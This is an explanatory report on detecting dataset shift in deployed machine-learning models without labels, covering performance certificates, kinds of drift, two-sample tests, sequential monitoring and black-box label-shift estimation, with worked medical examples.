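# Detecting Dataset Shift Without Labels, and Why Concept Drift Stays Invisible

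## What a performance guarantee assumes about future data

Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers used to test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. A hospital might test a pneumonia detector on last year's chest X-rays and then run it on next year's patients, who may be younger or sicker, or whose X-rays may come from a new machine. Whether the accuracy measured on last year's patients will hold for next year's depends on how the two groups differ. The hospital usually has to judge this from the X-rays alone, because confirmed diagnoses arrive late or never.

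In supervised learning, developers collect examples that each pair an input X (an X-ray, a patient record) with a correct output Y, or label (pneumonia, no pneumonia). They fit the model to some of the examples and hold out others to test it. The data they use to validate the model are called the reference data, and the data the model receives afterwards are called the deployment data.

### A certificate worked in numbers

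Suppose the hospital tests its detector on 10,000 independent cases and the detector is right on 9,000 of them. The observed accuracy is 90%. The true accuracy, meaning the rate over the whole population from which the cases came, could be lower, because the sample may have contained more than its share of easy cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem from 1963, limits how much luck of this kind can matter. In the form that the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

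true error ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of test cases and δ is the risk the user accepts that the bound fails. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0. Dividing by 2 × 10,000 gives 0.00015, whose square root is 0.012. The true error is therefore at most 11.2%, and the true accuracy at least 88.8%. A statistical guarantee like this on a model's error, computed from test data, is called a certificate.

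The 95% means that if the hospital drew a fresh set of 10,000 cases many times and computed the bound each time, at most one bound in twenty would fall below the true error. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 1,000 cases would give a margin of 3.9 percentage points and 100,000 cases a margin of 0.4. The formula does not depend on how the model works, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a simple rule, provided that the developers fixed the model without looking at the test cases.

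The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the data, and according to *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, the bounds are not valid without them. First, the test cases must be independent of one another. Ten thousand copies of one patient's record carry no more information than a single copy, yet the formula would give the same narrow margin as for ten thousand independent records. Second, new cases must come from the same distribution as the test cases. The test set can then represent future patients, because any of them could just as well have been in it. The textbook's example of a violation is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter.

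More test data do not help if the second assumption fails. With a million reference cases, the hospital could narrow its margin to about 0.1 points, but it would only have a very precise estimate of last year's accuracy.

### Three ways the data can change

"The same distribution" refers to the joint distribution P(X, Y), which assigns a probability to every combination of input and correct output. It splits into two factors in two different ways:

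P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X) is how likely each answer is once the input is known. P(Y) is how common each answer is, which in medicine is the prevalence of the disease. P(X|Y) describes what patients with and without the disease look like. Dataset shift is any change in the joint distribution of X and Y, which can be written as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). The standard categories name cases in which one factor in a product changes and the other does not.

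In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used in a clinic on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic for both. Accuracy can still change substantially. Suppose a model is right on 95% of routine cases and 70% of complicated ones, and 80% of the reference cases are routine. Its accuracy is 90%. If the share of routine cases falls to half, accuracy drops to 82.5%, well below the certified 88.8%, although the model and P(Y|X) haven't changed. If the share rises to 95%, accuracy climbs to nearly 94%.

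Inputs do shift like this in practice. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* covers a model that predicts from emergency-triage data which patients a hospital will admit. Over the six years from 2018, the mix of patients' complaints differed strongly from the mix in the 2016–2017 test data in every quarter but one, and patients' mean age rose by 1.7 years. A second classifier, trained to tell later visits from test-period ones, ranked a later visit above a test-period one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures show that P(X) changed. The change is covariate shift only if P(Y|X) stayed the same, which practitioners typically cannot verify without testing for it explicitly, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.

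In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. In an outbreak, the usual example, more people have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms as before. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do. When 1% of patients have pneumonia, 1,000 patients include 8 who cough and have it and 99 who cough and do not, so about 7% of patients who cough have pneumonia. When an outbreak raises the prevalence to 10%, the counts become 80 and 90, and 47% of patients who cough have pneumonia. P(Y|X) has changed, and so has P(X), since 17% of patients now cough instead of 11%.

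Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and correct outputs, and it is "pure" if P(X) stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a new clinical guideline that assigns a different label to a patient with the same features. Suppose the guideline lowers the threshold at which a test result counts as disease, and 6 in every 100 patients fall between the old threshold and the new one. A model that learned the old rule and classified all six correctly now gets all six wrong. If its accuracy was 90%, it falls to 84%, even though P(X) has not changed.

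By these definitions, label shift is also a form of concept drift, because it alters P(Y|X). The difference that matters for monitoring is that in label shift, a change in prevalence causes all the other changes, including a change in P(X). *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) explains why P(X) must change when there are two classes. If it stayed the same, both classes would need to have the same distribution of inputs, and no model could have learned to separate them. The table adapts the paper's analysis of which distributions change in each kind of shift.

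| Kind of shift | Inputs, P(X) | Outputs, P(Y) | Inputs for a given output | Output for a given input | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | change | may change | change | stays the same | Younger patients, same diagnostic rules |
| Label shift | change | change | stay the same | changes | An outbreak raises the prevalence |
| Pure concept drift | stay the same | usually change | change | changes | A new guideline relabels the same patients |

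The rows can overlap. In the rare case where sick and healthy patients never have the same feature values, a rise in prevalence meets the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues rule out this overlap by requiring that covariate shift also change P(X|Y).

The terminology is also inconsistent. González and colleagues list "prior probability shift", "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift" among the aliases of label shift, and "concept drift" has two meanings. Researchers who study data streams often use it for any change in the joint distribution. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines a concept as P(X, Y) and concept drift as the streaming counterpart of dataset shift, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) likewise counts a change in P(X), P(Y|X) or both. Authors who follow this usage distinguish "real" drift, in P(Y|X), from "virtual"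 drift, in P(X). Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer's survey of detection without labels, *One or two things we know about concept drift* (2024), states that only virtual drift has to be considered in this setting. So a detector of "unsupervised concept drift" usually detects changes in the inputs. Dolin and colleagues and Guan and colleagues use "concept drift" only for a change in P(Y|X), as this report does from here on.

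### What an operator can observe without labels

An operator who has only unlabeled deployment data sees the inputs and the model's predictions, and can use them to estimate P(X) and how often the model predicts each answer. P(Y), P(X|Y), P(Y|X) and accuracy all involve the correct outputs, which the operator has only for the reference data.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months the detector flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The model is the same, so the inputs must have changed, but the clinic does not know whether 5% is the real rate or whether the detector is still accurate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the real rate is even higher, since a model trained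 when pneumonia was rare should lean towards "no pneumonia" in doubtful cases. This inference assumes that the change is label shift. They write that detecting, measuring and correcting the shift is impossible without some assumption about how the joint distribution changes.

A formula in Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, makes the gap exact. They measure change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the change from reference to deployment data, the divergences add up along the same lines as the two factorizations:

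KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

Unlabeled data can be used to estimate KL(X) but not KL(Y|X). Since neither term can be negative, the estimate of KL(X) gives a lower bound on the total change. It gives no upper bound, because KL(Y|X) could be any size. In pure concept drift, KL(X) is zero and all of the change is in KL(Y|X).

Labels would close the gap, but Dolin and colleagues note that after deployment they are often delayed, costly or unavailable. They also cite a review which found that only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

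### The vocabulary of testing

Most methods for detecting shift are hypothesis tests, which start from a null hypothesis, usually that nothing has changed. For a monitor that sees only inputs, the null hypothesis is that the reference and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and a test that compares two sets of data this way is called a two-sample test. The analyst summarizes the difference between the two sets as one number, the test statistic, and estimates how often chance alone would produce a number at least as large. One way is to pool the two sets, randomly split the cases into two new sets, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. The p-value is approximately the share of random splits that produce a statistic at least as large as the original. If it falls below the significance level, a threshold set beforehand, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and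 raises an alarm. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), which compares shift detectors on image data, used the common level of 0.05.

The false-alarm rate is the probability that a test reports a change when there is none. In a valid test, this rate is no higher than the significance level, but that limit applies to each test separately. An operator who runs an independent test every week at the 0.05 level can expect two or three false alarms a year, and has about a 93% chance of at least one. Testing many input variables at once raises the same problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 variables, each is tested at the 0.0025 level instead of 0.05.

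Power is the probability that a test reports a change when there is one, and it grows with the size of the change and the amount of data. Suppose half of the reference patients are over 65 and the share in deployment rises to 55%. A standard test at the 0.05 level detects the rise only about 15% of the time with 100 deployment patients, and about 88% of the time with 1,000. A result of no change is therefore weak evidence of stability unless the operator knows the test's power to detect the changes that matter. Stricter control of false alarms makes the test miss more changes.

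What a test can establish also depends on which null hypothesis the analyst chose. Dolin and colleagues distinguish the hypothesis that the data have the same distribution as before from the hypothesis that the model's performance has dropped by no more than a tolerance τ, which the user sets according to how large a loss would matter clinically. Unlabeled inputs provide direct evidence about the first hypothesis. A performance guarantee concerns the second, and testing that directly requires labels. Inputs can shift while performance stays within the tolerance, and performance can also drop by more than τ when the input distribution has not changed. Rabanser and colleagues observe that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign, although in theory a shift can damage performance without limit.

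Researchers have reached four conclusions about what to do with unlabeled inputs. Some test them for any change. Others assume a particular kind of change, such as label shift, under which the inputs provide some information about the missing labels. A third group wants an alarm only when accuracy is likely to have fallen, and a fourth holds that fresh labels are needed to determine whether a certificate still applies.

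## The case for testing whether the inputs have changed

A certificate assumes that the joint distribution P(X, Y) stays the same, and unlabeled inputs can be enough to show that it hasn't. If P(X) has changed, the joint distribution has changed too, whatever happened to P(Y|X), and the certified figure is no longer proven. The pneumonia detector may still be 90% accurate, or it may have improved, but last year's calculation gives no reason to think so. The hospital needs diagnoses to measure the detector's current accuracy, but it can learn from the X-rays alone that the certified 88.8% no longer applies.

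This argument requires no assumption about the kind of shift, because any change in P(X) breaks the premise. A valid two-sample test also limits the risk of a false alarm to a level the operator chooses, much as δ limits the risk that the certificate fails. An alarm voids the certificate, but the absence of an alarm does not confirm it.

Testing the inputs cannot detect pure concept drift, as Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) accept in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*. But pure concept drift requires the distribution of inputs to stay exactly the same. Unless an operator has reason to expect that, Cobb and Van Looveren consider it a weaker assumption that whatever changed also affected the inputs. The effect may be small, so the case for testing depends heavily on the tests' power.

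### Comparing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the distribution of a single number, such as patients' age, in two sets of data. For every age z, the analyst computes the share of reference patients aged z or younger, F_ref(z), and the same share among deployment patients, F_dep(z). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over z of | F_ref(z) − F_dep(z) |

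Chance alone produces some gap even if nothing has changed. For a continuous feature, the likely size of that gap depends only on the number of cases, so the same threshold works for ages, blood pressures and pixel values. With n reference cases, m deployment cases and a significance level α, the test raises an alarm if approximately

Z > √( ln(2/α) / 2 ) × √( (n + m) / (n × m) )

With 1,000 cases in each sample and α = 0.05, the first factor is 1.358 and the second is 0.0447, which gives a threshold of 0.061. The hospital would get an alarm if the share of patients at or below some age differed by more than 6.1 percentage points between the two years.

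Most inputs have many features, and the usual approach is to test each one separately and apply the Bonferroni correction. With 32 features, each test uses a significance level of 0.05/32, or about 0.0016, which raises the threshold to 0.085. Testing all 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32-pixel color photograph raises it only to 0.108. The amount of data matters more. With a million cases on each side, the threshold for 32 features falls to 0.003, and the test will detect changes much too small to matter.

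The Bonferroni correction keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit however the features depend on one another, but it loses power when they are correlated. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, give an extreme case. A classifier with two classes outputs two probabilities that add up to one, so testing both is the same as testing one. Halving the significance level is therefore unnecessary, and it lowers the false-alarm rate to at most 2.5% instead of the intended 5%. They instead calibrate the threshold on the reference data. They split the data at random 100 times, compute a p-value for each split, and choose the level that only 5% of the p-values fall below.

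Testing features separately has another weakness that no calibration can fix. Suppose fever and a high white-cell count used to occur in the same patients and now occur in different ones, though each is as common as before. Neither feature's own distribution has changed, so the KS tests can't detect the shift. In experiments for their survey, Hinder and colleagues reversed the correlation between two features in simulated data, and feature-by-feature KS testing performed close to chance.

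### Comparing whole cases

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this weakness by comparing whole cases. It requires a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two cases are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / σ), which equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart. The number σ sets how quickly the similarity falls, and Rabanser and colleagues set it to the median distance between cases in the pooled data. The squared MMD combines three averages:

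MMD² = average k within the reference data + average k within the deployment data − 2 × average k between the two

If the two sets come from the same distribution, an old case resembles a new one, on average, as much as it resembles another old one, so the terms cancel. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within each set but 0.57 between them. Then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.14 = 0.06. With a Gaussian kernel, the true value is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so even a change only in correlations makes it positive.

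To decide whether 0.06 is more than chance, the analyst runs a permutation test, which compares it with the values of MMD² from many random splits of the pooled cases. The computation grows with the square of the sample size. A thousand cases on each side make about 2 million pairs to compare, and ten thousand make about 200 million. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by dividing the data into batches, computing distances within each batch and running an ordinary t-test on the results, which needs no shuffling. In the paper's simulations, this method had more power than permutation tests limited to the same amount of computation.

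A Gaussian kernel applies the same yardstick everywhere. If cases lie close together in one region of the data and far apart in another, no single σ suits both. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, therefore learn the kernel from the data:

k(x, x′) = [ (1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(x′)) + ε ] q(x, x′)

Here φ is a neural network that turns an input into features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs. The small positive number ε ensures that the MMD is still zero only for identical distributions, even if the network has learned something useless. The procedure has two stages:

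1. On one part of the data, train the network to maximize MMD²/s, where s measures how much the estimate of MMD² varies by chance. In large samples, this ratio determines the power of the test.
2. On the rest of the data, compute MMD² with the finished kernel and run the permutation test.

Without the split, the network would learn chance differences in the sample, and a valid permutation test would require retraining it after every shuffle.

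Liu and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.1, a later set that other researchers built to resemble it. Image classifiers are substantially less accurate on the newer set, but when its creators trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, they found no significant difference in the images. With 1,000 images from each set for training and 1,031 for testing, the learned kernel did best, detecting a difference in 74% of trials, while a Gaussian kernel with a tuned σ did so in 32%. The sample size can matter more than the method. On particle-physics data with four features, the learned kernel's detection rate was 11% with 1,000 cases and 100% with 10,000.

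### Training a classifier to tell old cases from new

The classifier that the creators of CIFAR-10.1 trained is an example of a classifier two-sample test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Label every reference case 0 and every deployment case 1.
2. Shuffle the cases and divide them into a training set and a held-out set.
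3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would achieve.

These labels record only which set a case came from, so the test needs no diagnoses. If the two distributions are the same, no classifier can do better than guessing, so accuracy on n held-out cases approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With 1,000 held-out cases, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, and the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if accuracy exceeds 52.6%.

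Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the test detects the change with a probability of approximately

Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z is 1.645 for a 5% level. With 1,000 held-out cases, the test detects the change 94% of the time if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, but only 35% of the time if it is 52%. A more flexible classifier may find subtler differences and so achieve a larger ε, but it needs more training cases, and fewer are then left to test on.

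The result of this test is easy to interpret. An accuracy of 70% means that the classifier correctly labels 70% of cases as old or new, and an investigator can start by examining the cases it most confidently assigns to the deployment data. However, the operator has to train a new classifier for each new batch of deployment data. The statistic also ignores the classifier's confidence, which makes it noisier. Liu and colleagues prove that the distance of the accuracy from 1/2 is an MMD, for a kernel that uses only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions. On the CIFAR images, the accuracy test detected the difference in 45% of trials.

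### Reducing the inputs before testing

Features that have not changed make it harder to detect a change in the others. Suppose every feature has an independent normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of one feature rises by 1 in deployment. This adds 1 to the average squared distance between an old case and a new one. With a single feature, squared distances between unchanged cases have a standard deviation of about 2.8. With 100 features it is about 28, so the same increase is harder to detect among ten times as much random variation.

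Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that the power of kernel tests falls polynomially with the number of dimensions, contrary to a belief that these tests cope well with many dimensions. This holds when the comparison is fair, meaning that the overall difference between the two distributions does not grow as dimensions are added. In their survey's experiments, Hinder and colleagues also found that every detector did worse when they added features of pure noise to their simulated streams. The change became harder to detect with MMD and a classifier test, while the KS tests produced more large gaps by chance.

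Practitioners therefore reduce each input to a representation, a smaller set of numbers, and test that. They can use random projections, the internal features of a neural network, or principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The reduction does not cause false alarms as long as the analyst fixes it without using the cases under test. If the distribution of X has not changed, neither has the distribution of any function of X, so an alarm about the representation is evidence of a change in P(X).

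The reduction can hide a change, because many different inputs may have the same representation. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct but speculate that they are very rare unless an adversary is at work. *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2022) shows that two popular kinds of detector, those that look only at single features and those that look only at principal components, can miss a change no matter how the analyst processes the result. Random projections can in principle detect any change, but they performed poorly in high dimensions. In the paper's experiments, the way the data were summarized mattered more than the choice of distance between the summaries.

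Black-box shift detection (BBSD) uses the monitored classifier as the reduction. In the "soft" version, the analyst runs a KS test on each of the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the classes and applies the Bonferroni correction. In the "hard" version, the analyst counts how often the classifier predicts each class and runs a chi-squared test, which compares each observed count O with the count E expected if nothing had changed:

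X² = sum over all counts of (O − E)² / E

Suppose the pneumonia detector flagged 100 of 1,000 reference patients and flags 130 of 1,000 deployment patients. If nothing had changed, we would expect 115 flagged and 885 unflagged patients in each group. The statistic is 2 × 15²/115 + 2 × 15²/885 = 4.4, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 3.84 and raises an alarm. BBSD needs almost no extra computation, because the operator already has the predictions. Lipton and colleagues proposed it for label shift, where it has a theoretical justification, but it cannot detect changes in input features that the classifier does not use.

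### What the benchmarks found

When Rabanser and colleagues wrote *Failing Loudly*, there was no settled practice for testing high-dimensional data such as images. They compared the main options on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They left the reference images alone and altered the deployment images by adding random noise; rotating, shifting and enlarging them; making small changes designed to fool a classifier; or removing images of one class. Some experiments combined two of these alterations. The alterations affected 10%, 50% or all of the images. The team tested samples of 10 to 10,000 images and averaged the results over five random splits.

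Soft BBSD performed best overall, detecting 47% of the simulated shifts with 100 deployment images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. KS tests on the raw pixels detected 36%, 54% and 72%, and a classifier trained to tell old images from new detected 21%, 51% and 67%. Hard BBSD detected only 57% with 10,000 images, which suggests that keeping only the predicted class discards a lot of information. Separate KS tests with the Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers. They ran MMD on no more than 1,000 deployment images because of the computation it requires.

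The table shows how often soft BBSD detected a shift, by the share of images affected and by the strength of the change.

| Simulated shifts | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of images affected | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% of images affected | 14% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| All images affected | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| Small changes | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
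| Medium changes | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large changes | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

When a tenth of 10,000 images had changed, the best method missed a third of the shifts. But the averages combine very different cases. With 10,000 images, soft BBSD always detected strong noise but detected the faintest noise only 10% of the time. Missing such faint noise matters only if it affects the classifier.

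The tests also flagged harmless changes, including a difference between MNIST's own training and test images, which researchers had generally assumed to come from the same distribution. The cause appeared to be the digit 6, which leans slightly to the right in the training images and is rounder and better centered in the test images. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵.

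Something similar happened with COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from different angles. The researchers used the angles from 0° to 175° as reference data and those from 180° to 355° as deployment data. The tests detected the change, but the classifier was no less accurate on the new angles. When the researchers mixed all the angles at random, the tests correctly detected no change.

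Both alarms were right if a certificate is read strictly, because the two halves of MNIST come from different distributions and a guarantee computed on one does not cover the other. But an operator who had paid for new labels because of the alarm would have learned that the classifier was fine. Rabanser and colleagues recognized this problem and proposed labeling a few deployment images, those that looked least like the reference data, to check whether the classifier still got them right. This separated harmful from harmless shifts in their experiments, but it requires labels.

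Later work found limits to BBSD. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt tested detectors on 21 datasets of structured records, the kind of data that most deployed models use, with ten types of simulated shift and between 10 and 2,000 cases. KS tests on the features and a classifier trained to tell old records from new were among the best individual methods on average, although the best one depended on the type of shift. They also prove that, for some shifts in P(Y), BBSD gives higher p-values when the classifier it monitors is less accurate, which makes the shift harder to detect. The best method overall ran soft BBSD alongside KS tests on the input features and calibrated the threshold on the reference data.

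### A universal detector of changes in the inputs

These benchmarks cover particular datasets and simulated shifts, so a detector that did well on them might still fail on some other change. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues ask whether one method could work for every data stream in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*. They call a detector universal if, as data accumulate, its highest false-alarm rate across all unchanging streams stays below its lowest detection rate across all changing ones. Universal detectors exist for changes in P(X).

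The proof pairs each input X with the time T at which it arrived. The distribution of inputs changes over time if and only if X and T are statistically dependent, meaning that knowing when an input arrived helps predict what it looks like. Detecting a change is then the same problem as testing independence, for which general methods already exist.

One detector built this way is DAWIDD, which Hinder and colleagues describe in their survey. It computes how similar each pair of cases is and how close together they arrived, then measures how well the two match. It shuffles the arrival times and repeats the calculation to find out how strong a match chance would produce. The analyst does not have to split the data into "before" and "after" in advance.

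This result is the strongest theoretical support for testing the inputs, because it has no counterpart for changes in P(Y|X), where Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues prove that no universal detector exists, even with labels. The guarantee for input changes ensures a correct alarm given enough data, but no single sample size is enough for every stream. A hundred cases may reveal one change while ten thousand are too few for another, so the certificate may have been invalid for a long time before the alarm comes.

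### Testing again and again

Operators usually want to keep checking the inputs for as long as a model is in use, so false alarms accumulate. A Bonferroni correction across 52 weekly tests cuts the risk of at least one false alarm in a year from about 93% to 5%. With 1,000 cases in each sample, it raises the KS threshold from 0.061 to 0.087 for one feature and from 0.085 to 0.105 for 32 features.

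Many systems test after every new case instead, on a sliding window of the most recent ones. Consecutive windows of 500 cases have 499 in common, so their test results are almost the same. Cobb and Van Looveren note that many detectors apply the ordinary threshold at each step, which keeps the false-alarm rate per step below the stated level, often far below it. In their simulations, the actual rate was orders of magnitude lower than the stated level. An operator who would accept one false alarm a month might get one in several years, and would miss real changes that a better-calibrated detector would catch.

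Sequential tests address this by controlling how long a detector runs before its first false alarm. The operator can ask for an average of one false alarm in 10,000 cases, for example, or for at most a 5% chance of one within the first 10,000. In one family of methods, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and, before each new case, bets that it will look unusual compared with the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. A detector that raises an alarm at 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the model.

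Cobb and Van Looveren point out that these betting methods, and related rank-based ones, work only when each case has been reduced to a single number. For richer data, one can instead simulate streams by drawing repeatedly from the reference data, and set a separate threshold for each time step to keep the risk of a false alarm constant.

Better calibration does not help with changes that everyone expects. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a model that identifies skin lesions at a clinic where patients of different ages tend to come at different times of day. The model learned from patients of all ages and handles each group well, but the patients on any given morning differ from the reference data. A test for any change will correctly flag this every day, and the operator may then miss an alarm that matters, such as one caused by a faulty camera. Cobb and Van Looveren propose a test in which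 the operator chooses a context variable, here age, and the test reports only differences that a change in that variable cannot explain. This makes the alarms more useful, but the operator has to decide which changes are acceptable, so the method no longer tests for every kind of change.

### Changes that window comparisons miss

Most detectors for data streams compare one window of cases with another, and the comparison depends only on the average distribution within each window. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, work out which changes these detectors miss even with unlimited data. Suppose a hospital has different patients at weekends, and a detector compares each week with the week before. Each window contains five weekdays and two weekend days, wherever it begins, so the two windows have the same distribution. In general, a detector that compares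 two adjacent sliding windows of equal length misses every pattern that repeats at exactly that interval. A detector that uses a fixed reference window instead misses patterns that repeat at the length of the sliding window and have the same average as the reference data.

The paper also shows how to construct such streams. Each case i is drawn from a distribution P with probability v_i, and otherwise from a different distribution Q. Each pair of windows that the detector compares gives one equation, which requires the average of v to be the same in both windows. Any solution in which the v_i lie between 0 and 1 and are not all equal gives a stream that changes, even though the two windows in every comparison have the same average distribution. The equations depend only on the windows, so a better distance measure does not help.

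Hinder and colleagues tested this on simulated streams of 1,000 cases, using sliding windows of 100 cases and a permutation test with MMD. On a periodic stream, the smallest p-value that a detector with two adjacent sliding windows produced anywhere in the stream was above 0.27 in nine runs out of ten, far too high to raise an alarm. A detector whose reference window grew over time easily found the change in the same stream. Running several window schemes together therefore makes missed changes less likely, since a change goes undetected only if every scheme misses it. Detectors such as DAWIDD, which analyze a single window as a whole without splitting it, are not vulnerable to this construction.

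How much such a miss matters depends on what the operator needs the certificate for. In the weekend example, if the reference data cover whole weeks and P(Y|X) has not changed, the certified figure still applies to the model's accuracy averaged over a week, but not to its accuracy on Sundays, which could be much lower.

The same property can also be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network by testing for changes in pressure measurements, which also vary with water use over the day and the week. With one-day windows, the detector flagged the weekends, but with one-week windows, the weekly cycle canceled out and the detector mainly flagged the leak.

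## The case for assuming a known kind of shift

A two-sample test can show that the inputs have changed, but not how accurate the model now is. An assumption about the kind of shift can make that accuracy possible to estimate. If one part of the joint distribution has stayed the same, we can estimate that part from the labeled reference data and infer the rest from the deployment inputs. Estimating accuracy without deployment labels is impossible in general, but as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, label shift and covariate shift each leave only one possible P(Y|X), which is enough to work out any classifier's accuracy.

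Suppose 10% of reference patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Among 1,000 reference patients, 80 of the 100 sick and 90 of the 900 healthy test positive. That makes 17% positive, and the test is right for 890 patients, or 89%. In deployment, 31% of patients test positive, and nobody yet knows which patients are sick.

### Recovering the new prevalence from the predictions

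Suppose the change is label shift. Sick patients then look the way sick patients always did, so the test is still positive for 80% of them, and for the same reason it is still positive for 10% of the healthy. If π is the new prevalence, the share of positive tests must be

0.8 π + 0.1 (1 − π) = 0.31

which gives π = 0.30. The test is now right for 80% of the sick 30% and 90% of the healthy 70%, so its accuracy is 87%. No deployment patient needed a diagnosis for this calculation.

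Lipton and colleagues extend it to any number of classes. A prediction Ŷ depends on the input alone, so if P(X|Y) stays the same, P(Ŷ|Y) does too. The rate of each prediction in deployment is therefore a linear function of the new class proportions:

P_dep(Ŷ = i) = sum over classes j of P_ref(Ŷ = i | Y = j) × P_dep(Y = j)

With k classes, there are k equations and k unknowns. Lipton and colleagues solve for the ratios w_j = P_dep(Y = j) / P_ref(Y = j), the factors by which the class frequencies have changed. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry C_ij is the share of reference cases that belong to class j and receive prediction i, and let μ be the vector of prediction rates in deployment. Then μ = Cw, so w = C⁻¹μ. In the example, the rows of C are (0.08, 0.09) and (0.02, 0.81), and μ is (0.31, 0.69). The solution is w = (3, 0.78), so sick patients are three times as common as before and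 healthy patients are 0.78 times as common.

The procedure, black-box shift estimation (BBSE), has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on half of the labeled reference data, or take one that already exists.
2. Use the other half to estimate the confusion matrix.
3. Run the classifier on the deployment inputs and count its predictions.
4. Solve the equations for w.

The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, because the method needs only a good estimate of its error pattern. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) traces the two-class version to a 1966 paper by the epidemiologists Gart and Buck. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes BBSE as a rediscovery of "adjusted classify and count", a method from research on estimating class proportions. Lipton and colleagues added error bounds and applied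 the method to inputs with thousands of dimensions, such as images.

### What the estimate requires

BBSE rests on three assumptions:

1. P(X|Y) is the same in the reference data and in deployment.
2. Every class that occurs in deployment also occurs in the reference data. A new disease would break this assumption.
3. The confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, this means that the test is not positive equally often for the sick and the healthy.

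An operator can check the third assumption on the reference data, but the other two concern deployment. If all three hold, the estimate converges to the true ratios as the data grow. Lipton and colleagues also bound the error for finite samples. With n held-out reference cases, m deployment cases and k classes, the following holds with a probability very close to 1:

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c / σ²) × ( ‖w‖² ln n / n + k ln m / m )

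Here c is a constant and σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the prevalence of the rarest class, which is 0.10 in the example, and for the test it is about 0.08. If the classifier cannot tell two classes apart, σ is zero and the bound is infinite. The term ‖w‖² makes the bound larger when a class that was rare in the reference data becomes common, so Lipton and colleagues advise collecting equal numbers of each class where possible.

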